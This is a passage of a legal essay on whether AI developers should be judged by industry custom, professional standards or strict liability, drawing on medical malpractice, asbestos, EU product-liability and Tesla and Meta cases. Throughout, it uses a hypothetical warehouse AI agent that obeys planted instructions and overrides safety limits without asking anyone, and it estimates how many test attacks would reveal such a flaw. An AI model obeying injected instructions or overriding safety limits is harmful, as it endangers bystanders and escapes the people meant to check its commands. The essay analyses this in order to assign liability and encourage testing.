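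Justice Utter, joined by two other justices, agreed that Helling should win but was reluctant to call the doctors careless. They had taken all the precautions their profession commonly prescribed, and he thought it illogical for judges without medical training to call this unreasonable. He preferred to describe the result as something close to strict liability. Between an innocent patient and a doctor who could have prevented the harm with a simple test, he would make the doctor bear the loss. An AI developer that lost a negligence case despite following industry practice might similarly complain that the court had found it at fault only to compensate the victim. Under Utter's approach, the developer would still have to pay but would not be called negligent.

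### The legislature changes one word

In 1975, Washington's legislature considered a bill that would have judged doctors by the skill and care "practiced" by others in the same profession. A House committee report said that *Helling* had prompted the bill and that the original version would restore the earlier standard. But the legislature replaced "practiced" with "possessed" before passing the bill.

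In *Gates v. Jensen* (1979), the Supreme Court of Washington had to decide whether the older rule had returned. Elisabeth Gates was 54 and severely short-sighted, which doubled her risk of glaucoma. In 1972 her ophthalmologist measured her eye pressure and got a borderline result. He looked at her optic nerves without dilating her pupils, saw nothing abnormal, and told her everything was all right. She returned to the clinic 12 times over the next two years with blurring and gaps in her vision. By the time the doctors diagnosed glaucoma, she was functionally blind. They could have dilated her pupils or tested her field of vision, both of which were simple, inexpensive and free of risk.

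The jury heard evidence that her doctor had followed the profession's standard, and it found for the defence. The Supreme Court of Washington ordered a new trial. It reasoned that ophthalmologists possessed the skill and learning to use the extra tests, whether or not they customarily used them in such cases. The new statute therefore still allowed the *Helling* rule, which the court now called "limited". Two justices disagreed on this point. Justice Dolliver wrote that the legislature had meant to bring back the professional standard, and that changing one word did not defeat that purpose.

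*Gates* was less drastic than *Helling* because it left the jury to decide what prudence required. Gates had requested an instruction telling jurors to consider the cost, difficulty and reliability of the extra tests, and the risk to the patient. Weighing these factors is a much better way to judge a profession's custom than declaring one precaution imperative. It also gives the defendant a fair chance to explain why practitioners leave the precaution out.

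The change from "practiced" to "possessed" could matter just as much in a law about AI. If a statute required developers to use the safety skills practised by other frontier developers, the developer in the warehouse example would comply, because none of its rivals required confirmation. If the statute instead referred to the skills they possessed, the plaintiff could argue that all of the rivals knew how to build a confirmation step. The developer might still win, but it would have to do more than point to its rivals' conduct.

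Washington moved further from the professional standard in a later case, *Harris v. Groth*, according to LexPlug. Another state law required the care expected of a "reasonably prudent health care provider". Justice Utter, now writing for the majority, read those words as a deliberate choice to adopt the principle of *Helling*. Not every state followed Washington, but others have also moved away from the professional standard. Choi cites Philip Peters, a legal scholar who argued in 2000 that courts were gradually replacing it with ordinary reasonable care. The American Law Institute's 2024 restatement continued in that direction.

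### What happened when states changed the comparison

Deference to custom affects who wins a lawsuit, and it may also affect how professionals work. Medicine provides some evidence on this because many states changed which customs they used to judge doctors.

Under the traditional locality rule, a doctor had to follow the practices of local doctors. States that abandoned the rule began to compare doctors with the profession nationally. Frakes (2013), in *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior*, examined how often doctors used various treatments and diagnostic procedures before and after states made this change. He estimated that the gap between a state's rate and the national rate shrank by 30% to 50% after the state adopted a national standard.

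Suppose that doctors nationally perform an operation 100 times a year per 10,000 people, while doctors in one state perform it 60 times. Reducing that gap of 40 by 30% to 50% would raise the state's rate to between 72 and 80. If another state started at 140, the same reduction would lower its rate to between 120 and 128.

Frakes and colleagues (2015), in *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?*, found a similar pattern in county data on surgery. Local rates moved towards the national rate after states adopted national standards, especially in rural counties. Both results suggest that doctors respond to the group that courts will compare them with. States chose their own rules, so neither study is as strong as a randomised experiment, but the repeated changes in different states make the evidence fairly good.

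In these studies, one custom replaced another. Doctors' practices became more alike, but that doesn't mean care improved, because the national rate for an operation may be too high or too low. The same limit would apply to AI. If four of five AI developers tested their agents for planted instructions, a custom-based standard would push the fifth to do so, but if none of them did, the standard would give none of them a reason to start.

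Studies of malpractice law have often looked at reforms such as caps on damages and found that liability had a limited effect on doctors. Frakes and Jena suggest that the custom-based standard may explain this, and that doctors may respond more when the law changes the standard of care itself. A doctor who already follows custom has little to fear from larger awards. Similarly, if custom were a complete defence for AI developers, doubling the damages they face would not lead them to take a precaution they all omit, because they would not be liable for omitting it.

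As Frakes explains in an appendix, the locality rule also required plaintiffs to use local doctors as witnesses, and it could be hard to find any who would testify against their peers. This problem could be severe in frontier AI if a court accepted only employees of leading developers as experts on custom, because a plaintiff would have to recruit from a handful of companies. Former employees and outside researchers may be easier to find, though they may know less about a company's current practices.

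*Helling* would be a more direct test than the locality reforms, because the court replaced custom with its own judgment. A good study would compare how often ophthalmologists tested younger patients before and after 1974, in Washington and in states that kept the old rule. Trade magazines provide weaker evidence that the decision influenced doctors. Optometric Management's *Top Triggers for Malpractice Suits* claims that *Helling* and one other lawsuit changed the standard of care in eye medicine more than any standards the professions had created. Ophthalmology Management's *Assessing Your Risks in Providing Medical Glaucoma Care* warned doctors that, after the Washington cases, prudence could require more than the profession's general practice. The warning reached practitioners, but a doctor who reads about a lawsuit may not test more patients, and an article that credits a lawsuit with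 a change may overlook improvements in knowledge or equipment.

### Whether AI developers resemble doctors

Most skilled workers don't get the professional standard, however long they have studied. Choi argues that courts should reserve it for work that meets three conditions:

- Practitioners must use considerable judgment because the science is uncertain.
- That uncertainty makes some bad outcomes unavoidable.
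- The work provides a vital service to society even when bad outcomes occur.

He does not think licences, degrees or codes of ethics are necessary or sufficient for courts to defer to a profession's customs. Architects and engineers have these, yet courts have sometimes stopped deferring to their customs and applied ordinary reasonable care. So neither the lack of a licence for AI engineers nor a company's published ethical principles would settle whether courts would defer to AI developers' customs.

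Choi finds the evidence on judgment mixed. Developers cannot predict exactly which settings will work best when they train a neural network, so they rely on trial and error, which is a reason to respect their experience. But they have fewer real choices than it first appears. PyTorch, a popular software library for building AI models, has 30 built-in functions for determining when an artificial neuron becomes active and 21 for measuring a model's errors, and people mostly use a few that have worked before. Developers can also measure how well a trained model handles data held back from training, while conventional programmers have no equally good way to estimate how often their software will fail. Choi therefore expects AI developers to agree on standard methods more readily than programmers have.

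This argument is more convincing for a model that sorts images than for a frontier model. A tester can count how many photographs of cats a model mislabels, but it is much harder to list every harmful thing an agent might do with access to a company's computers. Choi acknowledges that new, generated outputs are difficult to evaluate, that models often perform worse in the real world than in tests, and that attackers can make them behave strangely. Frontier developers could cite all this in support of deference to their judgment, while a plaintiff could argue that it should have made them more cautious about release.

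Choi finds the question of unavoidable harm easier, because he expects even competent work on AI to cause some harm. On whether the service is vital, he wrote in 2024 that AI had not become essential to society as software had, and he therefore favoured strict liability in the near term. He compares AI to aviation in 1938, when the American Law Institute classed flying as "ultrahazardous". Planes were harder to control than cars, a crash could do serious harm, and flying was not yet a common or essential way to travel.

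Under this scheme, the rule would change as AI became part of ordinary life. Courts would apply ordinary reasonable care where experts could agree on baseline methods, and the professional standard where they still could not. Developers' legal position could then improve greatly just as more people came to depend on them. Choi's reason is that society loses more when providers withdraw an essential service than an optional one. That is a fair concern for a rural hospital, but it is less obvious that a large AI company would withdraw a profitable service because it had to take reasonable care.

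The article is in some tension with Choi's essay *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, also from 2024. There he treats fault as the starting point for AI liability and leaves strict liability mainly to critics who think AI isn't ready for public release. He also remarks, as mentioned earlier, that the professional standard is arguably a better fit for AI. But he sees reasons to expect agreement on standard practices, including the small number of developers and the similarity of their methods. Sharma (2025) reads him as sceptical of the professional standard for AI engineers. On balance, that reading seems right for the present, but a defence lawyer could quote the essay in support of the professional standard.

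Choi expects that if courts treated AI developers as professionals, individual engineers would probably need malpractice insurance, which did not exist for them when he wrote. Sharma doubts that a new standard of care would achieve much by itself. She thinks the field would also need institutions to govern itself and a change in its culture.

Medicine and AI also differ under Judge Posner's distinction between customers and strangers. When ophthalmologists decide whom to test, the patient who might lose her sight would also pay for the test and bear its inconvenience. A frontier developer deciding whether to add a confirmation step weighs its customers' convenience partly against the safety of strangers, so its custom deserves less deference.

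Another reason to hesitate, according to Hurwitz and Lu, is that standards for AI are appearing unusually early, before the field has stable engineering practices or a long record of accidents. An AI developer's custom may be a year old, whereas a doctor's may reflect decades of experience with patients.

### When an industry has no custom of restraint

Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar who reviewed *AI Malpractice* for the online journal Jotwell in September 2024, raised a more practical objection. She agreed with Choi that strict liability was the best rule for the time being, but considered what would happen if a court applied the professional standard to OpenAI. In March 2023, the company had published a document that identified many of the ways people could misuse its models and described its attempts to prevent that misuse. Under the ordinary reasonable care standard, that document would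 help show that the harms were foreseeable. A jury could then decide the company's precautions were inadequate, or that it should have released the technology less widely.

Under the professional standard, the same document would help the defence. Crootof thought OpenAI could credibly claim to have done far more than most similar companies, and certainly more than custom required, because the industry had no norms of responsible release. It could then avoid liability for the harms it had not intended. The industry may have such norms now, but the objection applies beyond OpenAI. A rule that excuses whatever an industry's members usually do would give the most protection to industries that have not yet agreed on how to be careful.

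Choi has not answered this objection directly. His argument for short-term strict liability avoids part of it, since courts would not defer to AI developers' customs while those customs were still forming. In his essay, which appeared sixteen days after the review, he also makes two points that could serve as a reply. He notes that experts would have to explain the industry's customs in court, which would make its practices public. He also says that plaintiffs could still win without expert testimony when a practice was obviously unacceptable. Cybersecurity organisations have begun to list the worst practices in their field, and he wants a similar effort for AI.

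Those safeguards would catch a developer that stored its model on an unprotected public server, but they would do little about a precaution that every respectable developer omits. The missing confirmation step in the warehouse example might look careless after an accident, but a witness could truthfully testify that good engineers throughout the industry had considered the design acceptable. Public testimony might embarrass those engineers into changing the design, but the victim would still lose the case. The tolerance for minority schools of thought could make matters worse, because each of the few leading firms might present its own safety practices as a school.

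Crootof also worried about timing because a judge's choice of standard can become a precedent that is hard to undo, unlike a jury's verdict on reasonable care, which doesn't bind the next jury. An early decision to treat AI developers as professionals could therefore outlast the uncertainty that justified it.

She suggested that courts could apply different standards to different parts of a developer's work. In health care, a pharmacist who accidentally fills the wrong prescription may face the ordinary negligence standard, even though other decisions call for professional judgment. A court could similarly accept the field's custom on how to set a model's learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each training step. The jury could still decide whether it was reasonable to sell an agent that overrides safety limits without asking anyone.

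## Borel v. Fibreboard and what experts could have known

The dispute in *Helling* was over whether ophthalmologists, who knew about glaucoma, should have looked for it in younger patients. When sick workers sued the companies that made asbestos insulation, the companies raised a different defence. They argued that nobody could have known how dangerous the dust was to the people who installed the insulation. Here "state of the art" means the best available scientific knowledge. The defence can succeed where an appeal to custom would fail, because a company can't guard against a danger that nobody could discover.

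The leading case is the Fifth Circuit's *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), in which a federal appeals court applied Texas law.

### Six manufacturers and no warning

Clarence Borel installed insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 to 1969. He testified that at the end of a day he blew dust out of his nostrils "by handfuls". He knew the dust was bad for him, but he and his coworkers believed it dissolved in the lungs. In January 1969 a biopsy showed he had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. A year later surgeons removed his right lung, and doctors found mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. He sued eleven manufacturers and died before the trial. Four settled, the judge directed a verdict for a fifth, and six remained.

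According to the evidence, no manufacturer had warned insulation workers of the danger during Borel's career, and none had tested how its products affected the workers. The six companies argued that the danger was not foreseeable until about 1968. But a doctor in England had reported asbestosis in a textile worker in 1924, and American reports of the disease in insulation workers had begun by 1934. In 1947 a conference of government industrial hygienists recommended a limit on asbestos dust. Even an expert witness for the companies agreed that it was common knowledge in the 1930s that inhaling the dust caused asbestosis.

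The companies relied on a 1945 survey of insulation workers in naval shipyards, which found only three cases of asbestosis and called the work relatively safe. But 95% of those workers had been in the trade for less than ten years, and the disease generally takes ten to twenty-five years or more to appear. In 1965 Selikoff and colleagues published a study of 1,522 insulation workers in the New York area. Almost half had signs of asbestosis, and over 90% of those with more than forty years' experience had abnormalities.

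The jury found four of the six companies negligent for the same omission, which makes *Borel* a closer precedent than *The T.J. Hooper* for a case against the whole frontier AI industry. Its value as a negligence precedent is limited, though, because the appeals court upheld a strict liability verdict, not the negligence findings. The jury had also found that Borel himself was careless, which traditionally defeated a negligence claim, so his widow won under strict liability instead.

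The court's reasoning still applies to negligence because, as the court explained, negligence and strict liability are essentially similar in a failure-to-warn case. Under either standard, a manufacturer has to warn only of dangers it could reasonably foresee. Yet the jurors cleared Pittsburgh Corning and Armstrong of negligence and held them strictly liable for the same missing warning. The court called this inconsistency "puzzling" but let it stand. Borel did not handle their products until after 1962 and 1966, but those late dates do little to justify clearing the companies of negligence, since more research was available by then.

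### An expert's knowledge and a duty to test

The Fifth Circuit held each manufacturer to the knowledge and skill of an expert. A manufacturer must keep up with scientific discoveries, and the law presumes it knows about them. It must also test its products, with research "commensurate with the dangers involved", and may not simply wait for others to point out a danger. This standard is much stricter than the one in *Blyth*, the 1856 case about frozen hydrants, in which the court did not expect the water company's employees to know what an engineer would have known.

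The rule also makes it hard to argue from custom. Each manufacturer had to show that its own conduct was proportionate to its duty, and its competitors' failure to warn could hardly show that.

Knowledge was decisive in the asbestos cases because a warning costs so little. The burden of precaution, B in the Hand formula, was close to zero, so a company that could have known of a serious danger had almost no excuse for saying nothing. Causation was also fairly easy to prove. Borel had testified that if he had known the danger he "would have gotten out of it", and according to New Jersey Courts, judges in that state presume, unless the defendant proves otherwise, that a worker who receives an adequate warning will follow it.

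Many AI cases would be harder for the plaintiff. In the warehouse example, an attack with planted instructions might injure someone in the building next door. A warning to the warehouse would not help that person unless the warehouse acted on it. The plaintiff would probably have to prove both that the developer could have known of the attack and that a precaution more expensive than a warning, such as the confirmation step, was worth taking.

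### Courts divide over unknowable dangers

Under *Borel*, a manufacturer did not have to warn of a danger that even an expert could not have discovered. Courts in other states disagreed about whether to limit strict liability in this way. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982), the New Jersey Supreme Court took the position most favourable to plaintiffs and rejected the limit. Workers and widows in six cases had sued over exposures that went back perhaps to the 1930s. The manufacturers said that until the 1960s doctors had believed the danger was confined to textile mills, where the dust was much thicker. The court assumed this was true and still struck out the defence.

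In strict liability cases, New Jersey judges already treated manufacturers as if they knew their products' dangers, and the court now extended this to dangers that nobody could have known about. It reasoned that a company that sells an unsafe product should compensate the victims even if it was not at fault. It quoted Page Keeton, a law dean who had represented Pittsburgh Corning in *Borel*. He had asked why a company should pay for a risk that only a genius could discover, but not for an equally serious one that nobody could.

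The New Jersey Supreme Court soon moved away from this position in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), a case about an antibiotic, Declomycin, that had turned a child's teeth grey. The court held that drug manufacturers must warn of dangers they know about or should know about from "reasonably obtainable or available knowledge". California judges later described *Feldman* as rejecting the reasoning in *Beshada*. However, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey held in *In re Asbestos Litigation* (1986) that asbestos manufacturers still could not use the state-of-the-art defence against strict liability claims, and that singling them out in this way was constitutional.

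Most states that had considered the question limited liability to knowable dangers, and the California Supreme Court did the same in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991). Carl Anderson, an electrician, had worked around asbestos at a naval shipyard from 1941 to 1976. The court ruled that the manufacturers could present evidence that the risk was "neither known nor knowable" when they sold their products. Otherwise, it said, they would in effect become insurers of everyone who used the products, and companies might not be able to buy insurance against a hazard that nobody could predict.

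*Anderson* also explains how the knowledge test differs between negligence and strict liability. Negligence depends on what a reasonably prudent manufacturer would have known and warned about, while strict liability depends on what the best generally recognised science could have revealed. A company whose own tests contradict other scientists' findings might reasonably decide not to warn anyone, and so defeat a negligence claim, but it would still be strictly liable if the other scientists were right. Justice Mosk, who dissented in part, thought there was often little practical difference between the two tests.

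Mosk also described state-of-the-art evidence as "what everyone else was doing at the time". That is custom, whereas the majority was discussing scientific knowledge, so even a judge on a state's highest court could confuse the two in a case about the meaning of "state of the art". He still made a sensible proposal, which was that if the plaintiff proved a manufacturer actually knew of the danger, the manufacturer could not show the jury what others knew or did.

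These courts disagree about strict liability. In negligence, a defendant still has a good defence if no one could have discovered the danger, and *Beshada* itself calls state of the art "a negligence defense".

### The European development-risk defence

European product liability law puts a similar defence into legislation. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires member states to hold manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products without proof of negligence. Its definition of a product includes software, and DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that a recital, or introductory paragraph, treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. The new rules will cover products first marketed after 8 December 2026, a date set by an official correction in May 2026. The 1985 directive will still govern earlier products.

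Article 11(1)(e) contains the development-risk defence. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" was "not such that the defectiveness could be discovered". The word "objective" means that a company can't rely on its own ignorance. It also can't rely on its competitors' practices, because the test is whether someone could have discovered the defect, not whether firms usually looked for it. The company has the burden of proof, whereas in an American negligence case the plaintiff normally has to prove that the danger was foreseeable.

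Unusually, the knowledge relevant to this defence is that available when the company marketed the product "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". A manufacturer that can still send out software updates counts as having control. If researchers published the planted-instruction attack six months after the agent went on sale, a developer that could still update the agent would have trouble arguing that only the knowledge on the release date counted. The word "or" leaves some room for that argument, but accepting it would reward a company for ignoring a discovery it could have acted on.

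The table below shows how the rules apply to the warehouse accident, assuming that the developer gave no warning and that a court would treat the agent as a defective product.

| What was known about the attack | American negligence | Strict liability for failure to warn, under *Anderson* | European defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers had published it, but the developer's own careful tests found nothing | The jury may excuse the developer | Liable | Fails |
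| Nobody had published it, but proportionate testing would have found it | The jury may find a breach, as in *Borel* | Probably liable | Probably fails |
| Nobody could have found it | Not liable | Not liable | Succeeds, unless national law excludes it |

Article 18 lets member states exclude the defence in two ways. A country that already denies it may keep its rule if it notifies the European Commission by 9 December 2026. A country may also adopt a new exclusion, but only for specific categories of products, and it must show that the measure is proportionate and serves the public interest. It must then wait up to six months while the Commission considers the proposal. A government could, for example, try to exclude the defence for AI agents that operate machinery, which would put their developers in much the same position as asbestos manufacturers in New Jersey.

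Under the directive, only natural persons can claim, and they can't recover for property they used exclusively for professional purposes. A neighbour with burns would be covered, but a company whose building burned down would have to sue under other national law, where negligence might still matter.

### What an AI developer could have known

Under the expert-knowledge rule, published research would be important evidence against every AI developer, whoever wrote it. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites an April 2026 announcement in which Anthropic, a frontier developer, claimed that one of its models had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. A competitor that later released a comparable model could hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen its use in hacking. The announcement would not prove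 that the competitor's model had the same ability, but it would give the competitor a good reason to check.

A company may have reason to investigate a danger long before anyone has proved it. The experts in *Feldman* disagreed about whether early research gave the manufacturer of Declomycin such a reason. A 1956 article reported that tetracyclines, the antibiotic family that includes Declomycin, accumulated in the growing bones and teeth of mice. A 1959 article described 50 children with cystic fibrosis who had taken massive doses, 40 of whom had dark stains on their teeth. The plaintiff's expert said the manufacturer should have started investigating in 1956. The company's expert replied that the early research on patients involved only massive doses, and that nobody could really know about Declomycin without controlled studies of many cases.

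A similar dispute could arise over AI. Researchers might show that planted instructions can take over a small experimental agent. The developer of a larger commercial agent would argue that the experiment was artificial and that its own model was different, while the plaintiff would argue that the experiment should have prompted a test. The plaintiff would have the better argument if the test was cheap and the possible injury serious, even if the experiment alone did not establish that the commercial agent was dangerous.

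Declomycin also shows that it can be hard to apply findings from one product to related products. In November 1962 the manufacturer proposed a warning about tooth staining for all its tetracyclines. The Food and Drug Administration excluded Declomycin from the warning because there was practically no clinical evidence about that drug. Eight doctors complained of stained teeth in 1963, and the company added the warning that December. AI developers also release families of related models, and a flaw in one version is some evidence, though not proof, of a flaw in the next.

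Not every published worry should count as knowledge, because researchers have speculated about so many AI dangers that a plaintiff could probably find an article predicting almost any accident. A developer would know to add a confirmation step after a demonstration that planted instructions can override a safety limit, but not after a general prediction that agents will behave unexpectedly. The *Anderson* test refers to generally recognised science, so it might exclude a single unconfirmed paper, but a negligence jury could still decide that a prudent developer would have followed up the paper.

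If one developer discovers the attack and keeps it secret, only that developer has actual knowledge of it. A plaintiff suing a competitor would have to show that the competitor would have found the attack by properly testing its own agents.

### Testing when the tests are immature

Asbestos manufacturers could have run straightforward tests, such as measuring the dust around insulation workers, comparing it with the recommended limit and examining the workers' lungs. An AI developer may have no established test for the relevant danger. *Borel* requires a company to do research in proportion to the danger, but not to run a test that nobody knows how to design. A plaintiff could therefore still ask several questions about the developer's research.

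One is the amount of testing. Suppose that an agent obeys a planted instruction in one of every 1,000 attacks, and the developer tries 200 attacks before release. The chance that it sees no failures is

0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82.

So the developer would have an 82% chance of seeing no failures from a vulnerable agent, and would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A couple of hundred attempts might be enough for an agent that schedules meetings, but that number would be hard to defend for one that runs heavy machinery in thousands of warehouses.

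Enlarging a test doesn't help if it covers the wrong cases. The shipyard survey would have been just as misleading with ten times as many workers if nearly all of them had been new to the trade. Likewise, a developer that only repeats old attacks learns little about new ones. The Fifth Circuit observed that no manufacturer had tried to find out whether the recommended dust limits were accurate or reliable. By analogy, an AI developer should check its tests, perhaps by building a deliberately vulnerable agent and seeing whether the tests catch it.

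Causation limits this argument. If the best tests available at the time would have missed the flaw, running them would not have prevented the accident. The plaintiff would then have to argue that a developer that couldn't measure the danger should have limited the release or kept the confirmation step until it could. That seems a reasonable extension of *Borel*, but the case was about warnings, and the court did not hold that a company must keep a product off the market until it has adequate tests.

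### Whether liability rewards ignorance

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main way for tort law to govern frontier AI, but he thinks liability has a defect that no change in the rules can adequately fix. Society relies heavily on developers to discover new and poorly understood risks, but the threat of lawsuits is likely to discourage them from investigating and disclosing those risks. An earlier abstract of the article, published by The ALI Adviser, calls liability "actively perverse" in some important respects.

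An internal report that predicts an accident is excellent evidence for the plaintiff, and a company that never commissions one can't be forced to hand it over. If developers were liable only for dangers they knew about, ignorance would be a complete defence. The duty to test is meant to prevent this by making a company responsible for the dangers that testing would have revealed.

A calculation shows when that works. Suppose that a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its agent has a particular flaw. Investigating costs $1 million. If the flaw exists, fixing it costs $2 million, and leaving it in place would cause $50 million of injuries. The expected cost of investigating, and fixing the flaw if necessary, is

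$1 million + 0.2 × $2 million = $1.4 million.

If the developer doesn't investigate, injuries are expected to cost $10 million, but the developer pays for them only if a jury decides it should have discovered the flaw. Investigating is therefore cheaper for the developer only if the chance of such a verdict is above 14%.

For an attack that researchers have already published, the chance of losing might be 70%, so not looking would cost the developer $7 million on average. If nobody has described that kind of flaw, the plaintiff might struggle to prove that any reasonable test would have revealed it. If the chance of losing were then 5%, not looking would cost only $500,000 on average, and the developer would save money by not looking. The duty to test therefore answers the objection fairly well for familiar dangers but poorly for the novel ones that worry Ramakrishnan.

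Developers have other reasons to investigate. Customers won't keep buying an agent that follows strangers' instructions, and a public failure is embarrassing. Those incentives are weaker when the harm falls on outsiders or appears years later. The asbestos companies are a discouraging precedent. The *Borel* court described the duty to test as well established, yet none of the defendants had tested its products' effects on insulation workers.

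If a company can defend a negligence claim by showing that its own test results were reassuring, as *Anderson* suggests, the law may also encourage it to choose tests that its product is likely to pass. Plaintiffs can attack a weak test, but they need access to its details and an expert who understands them.

The duty to test does even less to encourage disclosure. *Borel* requires a manufacturer to warn its product's users, but a developer could quietly fix a flaw and then have nothing to warn them about. Publishing the discovery would help other developers find the same flaw. It would also give plaintiffs evidence that the danger was foreseeable. Crootof expected OpenAI's 2023 account of possible misuse to provide such evidence under the ordinary negligence standard.

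The European rules somewhat reduce the advantage of ignorance. A developer that never looked for a defect will struggle to prove that nobody could have discovered it. Once an injured person has presented a plausible claim, courts must be able to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and they will presume that the product was defective if it refuses. But a developer can't disclose the results of research it never did, and courts can use these powers only after someone has been hurt.

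Ramakrishnan proposes regulating developers before any accident, giving government bodies or credibly neutral experts the power to make sure developers investigate their models properly. This would address the problem more directly than a stricter duty to test, because the developer would no longer be the only one deciding whether to look for flaws. It could also make negligence suits easier to judge. Once an outside examiner had reported a flaw to the developer, a jury would not have to guess what the company might have found.

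## Two juries judge technology companies

Unlike the judges who wrote nearly all the decisions discussed so far, jurors don't give reasons for their verdicts. They answer a few questions on a form, so readers have to interpret a verdict from the claims, the evidence and the wording of the form.

Two recent verdicts are worth examining because the defendants were large technology companies with arguments that AI developers may also make. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, though the jury did not decide a negligence claim. In March 2026 a state jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent.

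### The crash on Card Sound Road

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along a two-lane rural road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot keeping the car in its lane. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles an hour on such roads, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car detected a stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but did not sound an alarm or apply its emergency brakes. It ran through the junction and hit the Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. These facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

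McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking, and he later testified that he knew it was his job to watch for stop signs. He had also believed the car would stop for a parked vehicle.

The evidence against Tesla was fairly specific to Tesla. Its owner's manual said drivers should use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, yet the company let them switch Autopilot on elsewhere. McGee had collected 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in three months. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and resuming Autopilot. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

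The victims' side brought four claims. Judge Beth Bloom rejected two before trial and sent the other two, strict liability for defective design and failure to warn, to the jury, according to the court's *Omnibus Order on Parties' Motions in Limine*. The law firm WSHB, which writes from the defence side, describes the alleged design defect as a system that drivers could activate in unsafe conditions and that did too little to monitor their attention. This description implies that the company could have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads and monitored drivers more closely.

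Causation was difficult to prove. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that restricting Autopilot to suitable roads would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have reached for his phone in any car. Other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot. The experts argued that the system had made McGee complacent and confused about what it could do. A plaintiff suing an AI developer may need a similar theory, for instance that an agent was right so often that warehouse staff stopped checking its commands.

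Tesla had previously won a trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, in which the driver had been drinking. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that in *Benavides* the victim was, for the first time, a third party.

### An industry standard that put the driver in charge

In its list of undisputed facts, Tesla relied on an industry standard, the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) scale of driving automation known as J3016, which classes Autopilot as Level 2. Under SAE guidance when Tesla built the car, drivers of Level 2 vehicles were expected to monitor the road, respond to hazards and decide when to use each feature. The plaintiffs' side agreed that if McGee had done this, he could have avoided the collision or made it less severe.

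Judge Bloom treated these points as undisputed and still sent the design and warning claims to the jury. This was sensible, because the SAE's scale divides the work of driving between a person and a machine but doesn't settle whether a manufacturer should let the machine run on roads that its own manual rules out, or keep offering it to a driver who has ignored it 23 times. The scale also gave little reason to make two people standing beside a parked car bear the loss.

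AI developers could face the same problem with a standard that labels their agents "human-supervised". Suppose such a standard required warehouse staff to check every command that overrides a safety limit, and an unchecked command injured someone. The developer could truthfully say that the staff had failed to do their part. The injured person could reply that the developer knew from its own logs that staff rarely checked, and that it could have made the agent wait for confirmation.

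The jury held Tesla 33% responsible. According to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*, the company owed compensation of $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Because these sums add up to the reported $243 million, the compensation figures must already be Tesla's 33% share, and the jury must have valued the whole loss at about $129 million.

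That division of fault weakens deterrence. In the earlier warehouse example, a developer that had to pay for all the losses would add the confirmation step once its chance of losing a lawsuit by injured strangers passed 25%. If it paid only 33% and the warehouse paid the rest, the chance would have to pass 76%. Adding punitive damages in the same proportion as Tesla's would lower the threshold to about 13%.

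In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it and found no new arguments in Tesla's request (Insurance Journal, 2026). The case is now before the Eleventh Circuit, the regional federal appeals court. Tesla blames the driver's recklessness and denies that any defect caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce support the company and warn that the verdict could stifle innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). The plaintiffs answered in September that the jury had heard enough to conclude that Tesla's claims about Autopilot misled McGee (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

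*Benavides* is weak evidence that a jury will condemn a whole industry's practice. The jurors could find against Tesla because of its manual, its records of McGee's driving and its marketing, without deciding anything about other carmakers. The practice also wasn't universal, since by 2019 General Motors sold a rival system, Super Cruise, that worked only on mapped highways. In that respect the case fits Hand's narrower reasoning in *The T.J. Hooper*, where one company had shown that the precaution was workable. The claims were also for strict liability, so the jury did not have to decide whether Tesla had taken reasonable care.

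### Instagram, YouTube and the reasonable platform designer

The Los Angeles plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman called K.G.M. in court papers, started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She said the platforms had addicted her and contributed to depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial* reports that her lawyers attacked endless feeds, autoplaying videos and notifications. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, were also named as defendants in the original complaint but settled before trial.

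K.G.M.'s case is a closer match for a suit against frontier developers because she claimed negligence and sued competing companies over similar design choices.

The judge gave the jury a separate form for each company. Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta began with the question "Was Meta negligent in the design or operation of Instagram?" and then asked whether that negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. Five more questions dealt with the failure to warn:

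- Did Meta know, or should it have known, that Instagram was likely to be dangerous when a minor used it in a foreseeable way?
- Did it know, or should it have known, that users would not realise the danger?
- Did it fail to warn adequately?
- Would "a reasonable platform designer or operator" in similar circumstances have given a warning or instructions?
- Was the missing warning a substantial factor in the harm?

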